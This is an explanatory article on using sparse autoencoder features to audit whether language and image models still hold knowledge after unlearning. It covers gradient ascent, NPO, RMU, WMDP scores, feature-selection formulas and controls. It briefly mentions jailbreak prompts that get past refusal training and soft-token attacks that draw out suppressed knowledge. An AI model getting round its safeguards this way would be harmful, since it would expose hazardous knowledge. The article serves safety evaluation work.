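# Using sparse autoencoder features to check whether a model still holds knowledge after unlearning

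## What is a feature audit of an unlearned model, and why look inside at all?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. A feature audit is one way to check the result, using the model's activations rather than its answers. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch. A second, much smaller network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), splits these vectors into many separate signals, called features. The auditor then checks whether the features tied to the targeted knowledge still activate.

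Developers want unlearning for several reasons. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which include private details, copyrighted books and some dangerous material, and they can reproduce parts of it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, traces much of the demand to law, particularly the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Safety is a separate motive. Most chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around this training. A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge can't reveal it even when such a prompt works.

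### The methods that recur

Unlearning usually starts from two datasets. The forget set contains the material to be removed, and the retain set contains material on which the model's behavior should not change. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state the aim as making the unlearned model behave like one trained only on the retain set. Four methods of doing this are common.

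- Retraining without the forget set. The developer discards the model and trains a new one from scratch on the retain set. This is the best method by definition, and for a large language model it usually costs too much. The result is clean only if training starts from random weights, since a pretrained checkpoint brings along whatever it learned earlier.
- Gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model's prediction error falls; gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set, so that the error rises. Nothing limits how far it can rise. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general abilities soon collapse as well and its output turns to gibberish.
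- Negative preference optimization (NPO). This is Zhang and colleagues' repair. For each forget-set answer the loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+(p/p_0)^{\beta}\right)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model now gives the answer, $p_0$ the probability under the original model and $\beta$ a constant. As $p$ approaches zero the loss flattens, so examples that the model has already unlearned stop pushing on the weights.
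- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU trains on activations instead of outputs. At one chosen layer it pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, while a second term holds the activations for retain-set text close to their original values. Later layers then have trouble processing what reaches them on the forgotten topic.

### WMDP and MMLU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Publishing the most dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so the questions serve as a proxy by covering precursors to those facts, closely related knowledge or components of them. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A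 to D it ranks highest. Unlearning aims to bring the score to 25%, the score expected from blind guessing.

A ruined model would also score 25% on WMDP, so researchers also test knowledge that unlearning should have left intact. They usually use MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) takes this typical approach, comparing results on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP with results on a subset of MMLU.

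RMU does well on these two tests. Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. With the larger Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and the MMLU score from 72.6% to 70.6%.

### Suppression and removal

Two very different models could get those scores. One never trained on any virology and guesses on every virology question. The other trained on all of it and still computes the right option in its middle layers, but its last layer scrambles the choice of letter whenever the question concerns a virus. Both score about 25% on virology and can do equally well on everything else. The difference shows up only when someone repairs the second model's last layer, after which it answers as well as it ever did.

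The second model is a case of suppression, in which the knowledge stays in the model but doesn't show in its outputs. Removal, which many papers call deletion or erasure, means that the knowledge is no longer there. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, defines the distinction by layer. A class of images is deleted when its representations are gone from every layer, and suppressed when they remain in the intermediate layers but the output is masked. Li and colleagues noted the same gap in their own benchmark, where an unlearned model might retain hazardous knowledge and simply refuse to answer.

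There is good reason to think that unlearning sometimes hides knowledge without removing it. The 2026 conference paper *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that language models that appear to have forgotten something can often regain their original behaviour after a little further training. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent, though designed to remove knowledge, mostly suppresses it, so that the model learns to give wrong answers when the topic comes up. They add that no current theory guarantees removal in a large language model and that no conclusive test for it exists.

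Whether suppression is enough depends on who can access the weights. It may be enough if a company runs the model on its own servers and users see only text, and Ren and colleagues accept it for many commercial uses. Suppression is weak protection when the weights are downloadable, because anyone can retrain or edit them. A deletion request under privacy law may also require more than suppression.

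One way to test whether a model still holds knowledge after unlearning is to attack it from outside until the knowledge comes out. A successful attack is some evidence that the model kept the knowledge, but a strong enough attack can supply the answer itself. Ren and colleagues describe a result by Chen and co-workers on "soft token" attacks, which optimize the model's numerical input directly instead of choosing words. These attacks produced text that the model had never seen in training. A failed attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either, because a better one might have succeeded. These limits are a reason to read the activations directly, provided that somebody can interpret them.

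### How a sparse autoencoder works

Activations are hard to read directly because a single entry of the vector tends to respond to several unrelated things, such as a punctuation mark and a topic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a proposed explanation called superposition. The hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than its activation vector has entries by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern spread over many entries. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions.

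It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and turns it into a code $z$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is often much larger than $d$ and nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero (hence "sparse"). The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the few entries that are active. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the standard equations:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

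$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function that keeps the code sparse, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the token in question. All the features together make up the dictionary. A common training objective minimizes

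$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

in which the first term penalizes bad rebuilding and the second penalizes active features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Other designs drop the second term and allow a fixed number of active features per input. Either way, training needs only a large stock of activations, and nobody has to specify in advance what the features should be about.

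The autoencoder never rebuilds the activation perfectly. The difference $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction residual, the part of the activation that no feature describes.

As a toy example, suppose activations have three entries, the dictionary has four features, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For each feature, it multiplies $x$ by the feature's direction entry by entry, sums the products, adds the offset, and sets a negative result to zero. On a sentence about growing a virus in a laboratory, the model's activation is $x = (4, 2, 0.5)$.

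| Feature | Direction | Sum of products with $x$ | Offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| viruses | (1, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 0 | 4 |
| laboratory methods | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| French text | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| recipes | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | −2 | 0 |

The sparse code is $z = (4, 2, 0, 0)$. The decoder adds four times the first direction to twice the second and gets $\hat{x} = (4, 2, 0)$. This leaves a residual of $(0, 0, 0.5)$, which is only about 1% of the activation's squared length. But if some detail of the laboratory procedure were stored in that third entry, the code would not contain it.

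### Feature labels and linear probes

Features in a real dictionary are numbered columns without the names they had in the toy case, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. A feature label is a short description of this, usually written by a language model. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that many others have since followed. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a feature was active and had it write a description, then had a language model use only that description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features of one dictionary, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning its predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction.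 Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat any such description as a hypothesis about the feature, which seems right given scores like these.

The older tool for the same job is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from whole activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared it to a thermometer because it takes a reading at one layer without altering the model. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each possible answer and converts the sums to probabilities. It must be trained on labelled examples of one property, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels, and a single dictionary can be used for many topics.

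To look for suppressed knowledge after RMU, Li and colleagues trained a four-way probe to predict the correct option from the unlearned model's activations. They trained it on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. At every layer it did only slightly better than chance, which they took as evidence that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. This evidence is limited because a probe that takes a weighted sum of activations can miss information the model stores in a more complicated form. A probe may also find information that the model never uses, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*.

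### The reasoning behind an audit

A feature audit puts these pieces together in three steps.

1. Find the features for the topic. The auditor runs the original model on the forget set and the retain set, passes its activations through an SAE and keeps the features that respond more to the forget set. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, who choose features in order to unlearn with them, compare how often and how strongly each one is active.
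2. Run the unlearned model on the same forget-set material and pass its activations through the same SAE.
3. See what still responds. If the test score has dropped to chance while the features are nearly as strong as before, suppression is the likelier reading.

Suppose the activation in the toy case changes to $(1, 2, 0.5)$ after unlearning. The virus feature drops from 4 to 1, a quarter of its original strength, and the feature for laboratory methods does not change. Some audits also test whether the model can still use what it has lost. Jang and colleagues, for instance, restored the original feature values in unlearned image classifiers and checked whether the classifiers could recognize the forgotten class again.

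The reasoning depends on two assumptions. One is that the features represent the knowledge. A feature labeled "viruses" may respond to any mention of a virus, including a news item about flu season, and a model can still represent the subject of a question after it has lost the knowledge needed to answer it. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against equating an inactive feature with absent information, because a dictionary may spread one concept over several features or fold it into a more specialized one.

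The other assumption is that the features mean the same thing after unlearning as before. The SAE learned its directions from the original model, and unlearning changes the weights that produce the activations. Suppose unlearning moves the virus signal in the toy case from the first entry to the third, so the activation becomes $(0, 2, 4.5)$. The virus feature no longer activates, even though the sentence is still about growing a virus and all of the original signal is still in the vector. Instead, the features for French text and recipes activate, at strengths of 3.5 and 2.8.

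## How is a feature audit carried out, step by step?

Published feature audits follow broadly the same outline. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete one, SAE-Audit, designed for text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Several of the other parts below come from work on language models, where researchers select features to suppress. An auditor can use the same selection rules because both tasks require finding the features first.

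1. Confirm that the original model has the knowledge and that the unlearned model no longer shows it. This takes only the outputs of both models.
2. Choose the layers to examine, using activations from the original model.
3. Choose the features on one part of the data. This takes a forget set, a retain set or matched prompts, and an SAE for each chosen layer.
4. Run both models on the same inputs and encode both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE. From here on the auditor needs the weights of both models.
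5. Measure persistence, meaning how much of each feature's original response remains, on data that played no part in step 3.
6. Compare the result with control features.

An outside tester who can only send prompts cannot get past step 1. Someone who downloads an unlearned model also cannot complete the audit if the developer never released the original. A tester who has both models needs a moderate amount of compute. One SAE-Audit run, including training its SAEs, takes about an hour and a half on four data-center GPUs.

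### Confirming that there is something to audit

A weak feature is little evidence of unlearning if the original model never had the knowledge. Multiple-choice scores exaggerate what a model knows, because some of the right answers are guesses. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) therefore gave Gemma 2 2B each WMDP question in all 24 orders of its four options and kept only the questions it got right every time. That left 522 of 1,273 questions in biology and 275 of 1,987 in cybersecurity. An auditor who used the full cybersecurity set would mostly be looking for knowledge that this model never reliably had.

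Shi and colleagues apply three checks to every combination of prompt and random seed. The original model must draw the target when prompted for it, the original model must not draw the target when prompted for something else, and the edited model must fail to draw the target when prompted for it. In about a fifth of 15,600 candidate cases, the edited model still drew the target, which is a failure of unlearning that is visible in the pictures and needs no audit. Shi and colleagues dropped 11 of their 78 pairings of a concept with an erasure method because too few cases passed.

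The auditor should also look at what the unlearned model writes, because any feature reading would be hard to interpret if the model mostly returned empty replies. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, strongly suppressed selected features in LLaDA-8B, a language model that produces text by filling in masked words over several rounds. This lowered its WMDP cybersecurity score from 43% to 27%, close to chance. But on a sample of 100 of these questions, the model returned an empty reply 91 times, and in 24 of those cases it still ranked the correct letter highest among the four answer options.

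When an audit compares several unlearning methods, each should have suppressed the model's correct answers to a similar degree. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) study the unlearning of famous people in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. To compare the models' internals, they run each method until the model answers no question about the person correctly, up to a maximum of 200 rounds of training.

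### Choosing layers

Each SAE reads one layer, and even a small language model has dozens, so an audit involves choosing which to inspect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, tried six of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. At each, they suppressed the 10, 50 or 100 features most tied to cybersecurity and measured the drop in the WMDP score. The drop was largest at layer 3 and shrank with depth. This test finds the layer where interference does the most harm, but a change at layer 3 can disturb the 23 layers after it, so the knowledge may be easier to read elsewhere. Ashuach and colleagues inspected features of the same model at layer 14, reasoning that later layers tend to be easier to interpret.

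SAE-Audit ranks layers by how the original model responds to the concept. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between the average activation at layer $\ell$ on a prompt that names the target and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Shi and colleagues use two scores:

$$C_\ell = \frac{\lVert \text{mean}(\delta_\ell) \rVert}{\lVert \text{SD}(\delta_\ell) \rVert}, \qquad Q_\ell = \frac{\lVert \text{mean}(\delta_\ell) \rVert}{\text{mean}\,\lVert h^-_\ell \rVert}$$

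where SD is the standard deviation across prompts and seeds and $h^-_\ell$ is the activation on the prompt without the target. $C_\ell$ is high where the response is consistent, and $Q_\ell$ where it is large compared with the background. They examine the top three of 38 blocks. The two scores never picked the same three, so they ran every audit twice, and the choice changed how many erased concepts they could bring back.

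Neither score uses the edited model. This is a sensible precaution, because picking the layers that unlearning changed most would almost guarantee that the auditor finds weakened features.

### Choosing features

The auditor first sets some data aside. Shi and colleagues write prompts for each concept in five families of scenes, such as streets or close-ups, and use three families for choosing features, one for tuning and one for testing. Splitting by family keeps near-copies of a prompt from appearing in more than one of these sets.

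The choice of retain set also affects which features are selected. Wang and colleagues, like several others, use encyclopedia text, so almost any feature for computing can be mistaken for a feature for cyberattacks. Ashuach and colleagues compare 5,000 virology abstracts with 5,000 general biology abstracts, all cut to 1,000 characters, so that features for biology as a whole tend to cancel out.

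The simplest selection rule counts how often each feature fires, that is, how often its strength is above zero. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) discards every feature that fires on more than a chosen share of tokens in the retain set, for example 1%, and ranks the rest by how often they fire on the forget set.

Counting ignores strength. Seo and Kim instead score feature $j$ by the gap in its mean squared activation, where $z_j$ is its strength on a token and $E_F$ and $E_R$ are averages over the forget and retain sets:

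$$s_j = E_F[z_j^2] - E_R[z_j^2]$$

They take the 64 highest-scoring features at each layer. Muhamed and colleagues, and after them Wang and colleagues, divide instead of subtracting:

$$\rho_j = \frac{E_F[z_j^2]}{\max(E_R[z_j^2],\ \varepsilon)}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Features with ratios in the top few percent (the top 5% in Muhamed and colleagues' biology experiment) are then ranked by the numerator alone.

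There is an argument for squaring. Muhamed and colleagues assume that switching a feature off shifts the model's output in proportion to the feature's strength, and that the output varies around its mean with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected change in the output distribution, measured as a KL divergence, is then

$$\frac{\lVert u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\, E[z_j^2],$$

where $u_j$ is the shift per unit of strength. The first factor differs from feature to feature, so a large squared activation doesn't by itself make a feature important. In the ratio $\rho_j$ this factor cancels, because both halves concern the same feature. It doesn't cancel in the gap $s_j$ or in the second round of ranking.

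CRISP, the unlearning method of Ashuach and colleagues, uses counts first and strengths second. With $\phi_j$ for the number of tokens on which feature $j$ fires, the two quantities are

$$\Delta\phi_j = \phi_j(F) - \phi_j(R), \qquad r_j = \frac{\sum_{F} z_j}{\sum_{R} z_j + \varepsilon}.$$

CRISP takes the $k$ features with the largest count difference and keeps those whose activation ratio $r_j$ reaches a threshold.

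For image classifiers, Jang and colleagues treat each feature as a crude detector for one class. Its precision $P$ is the share of its firings that fall on images of the class, and its recall $C$ is the share of the class on which it fires. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

They first discard features that never fire or always fire, then keep the top 20 per class on one dataset and the top 40 on another. To check the selection, they switch those features off in the original model. Accuracy on the class fell by 83 to 99 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. This check takes little compute, and an auditor of a language model could do the same because the original model is already available.

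These rules can give very different results. In the following invented example, the forget and retain sets have 1,000 tokens each, and each feature fires at a single fixed strength.

| Feature | Forget tokens | Retain tokens | Strength | Gap in mean square | Ratio of mean squares | Count difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biology in general | 400 | 200 | 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 200 | 0.50 |
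| growing viruses | 20 | 1 | 6 | 0.7 | 20 | 19 | 0.04 |
| line breaks | 900 | 800 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 100 | 0.67 |

The gap and the F1 score both rank the line-break feature first, while the count difference ranks the general biology feature first. Only the ratio ranks the virus feature first. Discarding every feature that fires on more than 1% of retain tokens would also leave only the virus feature. CRISP would end up with the virus feature if $k$ were large enough to include it and the ratio threshold were, say, 3.

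The ratio can also mislead, because it gives an enormous score to a feature that fired once on the forget set by accident and never on the retain set. The papers that use it therefore add a second condition. The F1 score does badly here mostly because the data are split into two equal halves, so a feature that fires on everything scores 0.67. With ten equal classes, as in Jang and colleagues' datasets, the same feature would score 0.18.

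For knowledge about a person, Yamashita and colleagues look for features that separate names the model knows from names it doesn't. They take known names from Wikipedia and unknown ones from a dataset of invented people, and read the features at the last token of each name. The score is the difference between two firing rates:

$$s_j = r_j^{\text{known}} - r_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

The unlearning method works on features with a score above 0.4, which signal a familiar name, and on those below −0.4, which signal an unfamiliar one. None of these features is specific to the person being unlearned. They can show whether the model still treats Stephen King's name as familiar, but not which of his books it retains information about.

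The selected features depend on which texts are sampled, whatever selection rule is used. Seo and Kim redrew their 48 texts per corpus at random many times and used the squared-activation gap to select features from each draw. Two draws shared roughly 42 to 45 of the 64 features selected at a layer. An auditor can also repeat the selection on random draws and keep the features that recur.

Some unlearning methods themselves work through SAE features. CRISP, for example, trains the model to weaken a particular list of features, so low activations for those features mainly confirm that the training weakened them. A fairer audit would rely on a dictionary or layer that the training did not use.

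### Matched prompts

The rules so far compare two different collections of text, which may also differ in style, length or format. SAE-Audit avoids this by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the target. In one pair, the first prompt describes a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk and the second describes a photo of a dog on the same sidewalk. When the target is an artist's style, the second prompt replaces it with neutral realist wording and keeps the same subject.

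For each pair and seed, the contrast $d_j$ is the feature's average strength on the prompt with the target minus its average strength on the prompt without it. Shi and colleagues write $\mu_{N,j}$ for the mean contrast in the original model and define the feature's specificity as

$$A_j = \frac{|\mu_{N,j}|}{\text{SD}(d_{N,j}) + \varepsilon}.$$

The denominator marks down features whose contrast is large on a few pairs and absent on the rest.

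Which features the audit can detect depends on the concept chosen for comparison. If cats are compared with dogs, features for fur and four legs have a contrast near zero and drop out, even though a model needs both to draw a cat. Pairs are also harder to write for language models. One name can be swapped for another, but a page on virus culture has no obvious counterpart.

### Encoding both models with one dictionary

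The auditor now runs both models and passes both sets of activations through the same fixed SAE. Shi and colleagues train a separate SAE for each chosen block, using only the original model's activations on the scenes set aside for choosing features. The audits of language models mostly use published SAE collections, such as Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models.

With one dictionary for both models, each feature has the same direction in both, so the auditor can compare its strengths directly. Two SAEs trained separately would number their features differently and might divide the concepts differently. In case unlearning has moved a class from one feature to another, Jang and colleagues also pair up the two models' features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall one-to-one matching.

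The original and edited models should also receive the same inputs. This is easy when a language model reads a fixed text, but harder with image generators. Two diffusion models that start from the same noise produce increasingly different pictures. Halfway through, the edited model is processing a picture with no cat in it, and a cat feature may be weak simply for that reason. To test this for one edit that erases cats, Shi and colleagues gave both models identical half-finished pictures. The weakening was still visible, but the most affected features overlapped little with those from the ordinary runs.

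### Measuring persistence

SAE-Audit defines persistence as the edited model's mean contrast $\mu_{E,j}$ divided by the original's, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$R_j = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{sign}(\mu_{N,j})\ \mu_{E,j}}{|\mu_{N,j}| + \varepsilon},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

A suppressed-feature score then combines it with specificity:

$$V_j = A_j\,(1 - R_j)$$

This is high for features that were closely tied to the target and have since lost their response to it.

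Suppose a feature has the following strengths on four pairs of prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Original: cat | Original: dog | Contrast | Edited: cat | Edited: dog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The original contrast has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the specificity is 4/2 = 2 (ignoring $\varepsilon$). In the edited model, the mean contrast is 1, so the persistence is 1/4 = 0.25 and the suppressed-feature score is 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5.

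Counting only how often the feature fires would show no change, because it is above zero on all eight prompts in both the original and the edited model. Firing rate can also exaggerate a change. If a feature's strength drops from 0.1 to 0 everywhere, its firing rate falls to zero even though the change is trivial. Yamashita and colleagues use firing rate to measure persistence. They input 20 forgotten names and record how often the top five known-name features and the top five unknown-name features fire at each layer. After successful unlearning, the known-name features should fire less and the unknown-name features should fire more. A measure restricted to the forgotten material's own features would miss that increase.

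Limiting persistence to between 0 and 1 hides some distinctions. If the edited model's contrast were −3, persistence would be 0, even though the feature would still distinguish cats from dogs with the sign reversed. If the contrast doubled from 4 to 8, persistence would be 1, the same as if it had not changed. The formula also uses only differences, so a feature that responds at strength 5 to both cats and dogs has a persistence of 0, even though it still fires as strongly as before.

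Persistence should be measured on data that was not used to choose the features. In SAE-Audit, Shi and colleagues instead compute both specificity and persistence on the scenes from which they choose the features, and save the held-out scenes for testing whether the features can restore the concept. Ranking by $V_j$ favors features whose contrast happened to be high in the original model and low in the edited one, so the loss of contrast on those scenes will look somewhat larger than it is. Recomputing both contrasts for the same features on new prompts would correct this.

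### Controls

A persistence of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If unlearning had shrunk every activation in the model to a quarter of its size, every feature might have a persistence of about 0.25.

To test for this kind of general damage, the auditor draws as many random features from the same dictionary as the audit uses and measures their persistence on the same inputs. The random features should have been active before unlearning, since an inactive feature can't get weaker. If they have weakened as much as the forget-associated features, the loss isn't specific to the topic. The same control works in a restoration test, in which the auditor puts the original feature values back into the unlearned model. Shi and colleagues shuffle the values they would restore and assign them to an equal number of other features. If this also brings the concept back, the choice of features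 didn't matter.

Random directions of equal size go outside the dictionary altogether. They matter when the auditor changes activations as well as reading them, and they show whether any push of that strength would have had the same effect. Getting the size right takes some care. Seo and Kim found that the directions of selected features carry more of the model's activation than random directions do, so the same setting suppresses less when applied to random ones. They correct for this by multiplying the suppression strength for random directions by

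$$\sqrt{E_{\text{selected}} / E_{\text{random}}},$$

where $E$ is the average squared length of the activation's projection onto the directions in question. The multiplier came to between 1.2 and 1.4 at the three layers they used.

Their results show how much can depend on the control. Suppressing the selected features lowered the model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.0% to 41.2% on average, while suppressing random features from the dictionary lowered it only to 42.5%, so the selected features seem to be relevant. But random directions lowered the score to 41.1%, and to 40.5% after the correction for size, with a slightly larger drop in MMLU. The selected features have no clear advantage over random directions. The experiment tested features as a means of unlearning, but the choice of control matters in the same way when an auditor puts feature values back into a model.

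To test whether the effect is specific to the target, the auditor repeats the whole selection for a different subject, which takes a second set of texts or prompts but no further access. If features for trucks have weakened as much as features for cats, unlearning has affected more than its target. In a restoration test, values taken from the truck features should not restore the model's knowledge of cats. This control is stricter than using randomly chosen features, since the truck features also form a coherent set that the model uses together. Shi and colleagues also test features that are tied to the target but that the edit left unchanged, ranked by $A_j R_j$. Restoring those should have little effect if the weakened features are the ones that matter.

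Developers can test whether further training alone lowers the score by repeating the unlearning run without the forgetting term. Outsiders usually can't run this control because it needs the training setup. When Seo and Kim ran it with everything else unchanged, the cybersecurity score stayed at 43.1%, so further training alone did not explain the larger drops.

The most informative comparison is with a model trained without the material, because zero is often the wrong target for persistence. Even a model trained without a single virology paper would respond to the word "virus", so the auditor needs to know whether the unlearned model responds more than such a model would. Retraining a model for this comparison is expensive. A model trained from new random weights would also arrange its directions differently, so the original SAE could not be used to compare the two models feature by feature.

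Yamashita and colleagues use a substitute that needs no second model. They replace the person's name with an invented one, so that "Who is Harry Potter?" becomes "Who is Jaime Vasquez?", and run the original model on the new question. The activations show how that model represents a name it has no information about, in directions that its SAE can read. By this standard, unlearning has worked when the unlearned model's activations on the real name are close to the original model's activations on the invented one. This is only an approximation, as they accept, because a model trained on no text about Stephen King would still have been trained on text about other Stephens and Kings.

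## Which unlearning methods leave a language model's features active?

Only one published study seems to measure the same SAE features in language models unlearned by several different methods. Its clearest result is that gradient ascent weakens some of the features for a familiar name but leaves the activations full of words connected with the person. There is less evidence on NPO and RMU, and most of it comes from measurements that don't use an SAE.

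### The one direct comparison

Yamashita and colleagues took their targets from RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark of questions about 200 famous people. They compared their own method with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested three versions of each of the other methods, trained on passages about the person, on the person's full name, or on only the last token of the name.

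Yamashita and colleagues measured the firing rates after unlearning had reduced the models' correct answers about the person to zero, or as close to zero as it could get in 200 rounds. They look for known-name features to fire less and unknown-name features to fire more. After gradient ascent on Llama, the known-name features fired somewhat less but the unknown-name features did not fire more, so they infer that the model still recognizes the person. Their own method produced both changes. The methods hardly differed in the early layers.

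The firing rates appear only in charts, without numbers, and the charts for NPO, RMU and Gemma are in an appendix that doesn't discuss them. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that, in general, methods which only suppress outputs leave the person's internal representation largely intact. This conclusion covers gradient ascent and NPO but not RMU, which they class separately because it trains on activations.

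They also measured the attribute rate, which needs no SAE. They took the activation at the last token of the person's name, compared it with the model's vector for every token in its vocabulary, and listed the 50 best matches. The attribute rate is the share of these 50 that also occur in the benchmark's passages about the person, leaving out common words and word fragments. For Stephen King, the matches might include "horror" and "Maine". If ten of the 50 were in the passages, the rate would be 20%.

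All three versions of gradient ascent left the attribute rate on Llama almost unchanged. Yamashita and colleagues' method lowered it substantially, mostly in the middle and later layers. The attribute rate is better evidence than the firing rates because none of the methods trained on it. It is also a more direct measure of what the model knows about the person in question, since a known-name feature fires for any famous person, while the related words are mostly about that person.

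A developer would probably not release the models measured here, because pushing gradient ascent this far often severely damages other knowledge. In a separate test on 100 people, Yamashita and colleagues stopped each run before accuracy on other knowledge dropped by more than 10%. The models still answered most questions about the person correctly, except for Llama under the new method. The ranges below cover the three versions of each rival method.

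| Method | Correct answers about the person, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5–69.1% | 71.6–75.3% |
| NPO | 69.3–75.4% | 73.9–76.5% |
| RMU | 56.9–79.2% | 73.9–75.1% |
| Yamashita and colleagues' method | 46.8% | 57.1% |

There is no need to check a model's features for retained knowledge when it still answers two thirds of the questions. The feature readings come from models that had unlearned much more and were probably more damaged. If anything, this makes the steady attribute rate under gradient ascent more striking, because one might expect such heavy training to disrupt it.

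### Comparisons that stop at the outputs

CRISP's evaluation includes rival methods and its paper has a section on features, so it could be mistaken for a second comparison. Ashuach and colleagues tested it against RMU and ELM, which shifts the model's predictions on the forgotten topic towards those for a harmless one. They tried 200 settings for each method and kept the best. In the table, ordinary biology means the high-school and college biology questions of MMLU. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

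| Model | Method | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 41.0% |
| | ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 33.7% |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% | 33.9% |
| | ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 28.9% |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 28.7% |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 27.3% |

On Gemma, the three methods get almost the same score on hazardous biology, but CRISP does much less harm to the model's performance on ordinary biology. The scores don't show whether the methods also have different effects inside the model.

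The feature analysis doesn't show this either, because it covers only the features that CRISP's selection rule sorts into groups, at layer 24 of Llama and layer 14 of Gemma. Features that respond more to the virology abstracts mostly have labels about viral infections, vaccines or the spread of disease, while those that respond more to general biology have labels such as clinical research and orthopedic surgery. This suggests the selection is sensible, but Ashuach and colleagues report no feature readings from the RMU or ELM models, and none from the CRISP models after training.

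Such readings would help explain some of the models' text. After unlearning with RMU, Llama continues "Viral replication requires host cells" with text that breaks down into disconnected words. After CRISP, it continues with sensible text about viral proteins. Ashuach and colleagues count the CRISP result as a success because they want to remove expert virology and keep ordinary biology. Yet one of the features that CRISP selects at layer 24 responds to the words "virus" and "viral". Either this feature still activates on harmless sentences, or the model can write about viruses without it. If the model can write about viruses without it, the feature's inactivity would be little evidence of what knowledge the model holds.

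Other work on unlearning with SAEs also compares methods only by their outputs. Wang and colleagues compare the accuracy of their method with that of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) removes knowledge of invented authors from three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. It compares its method with RMU and with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

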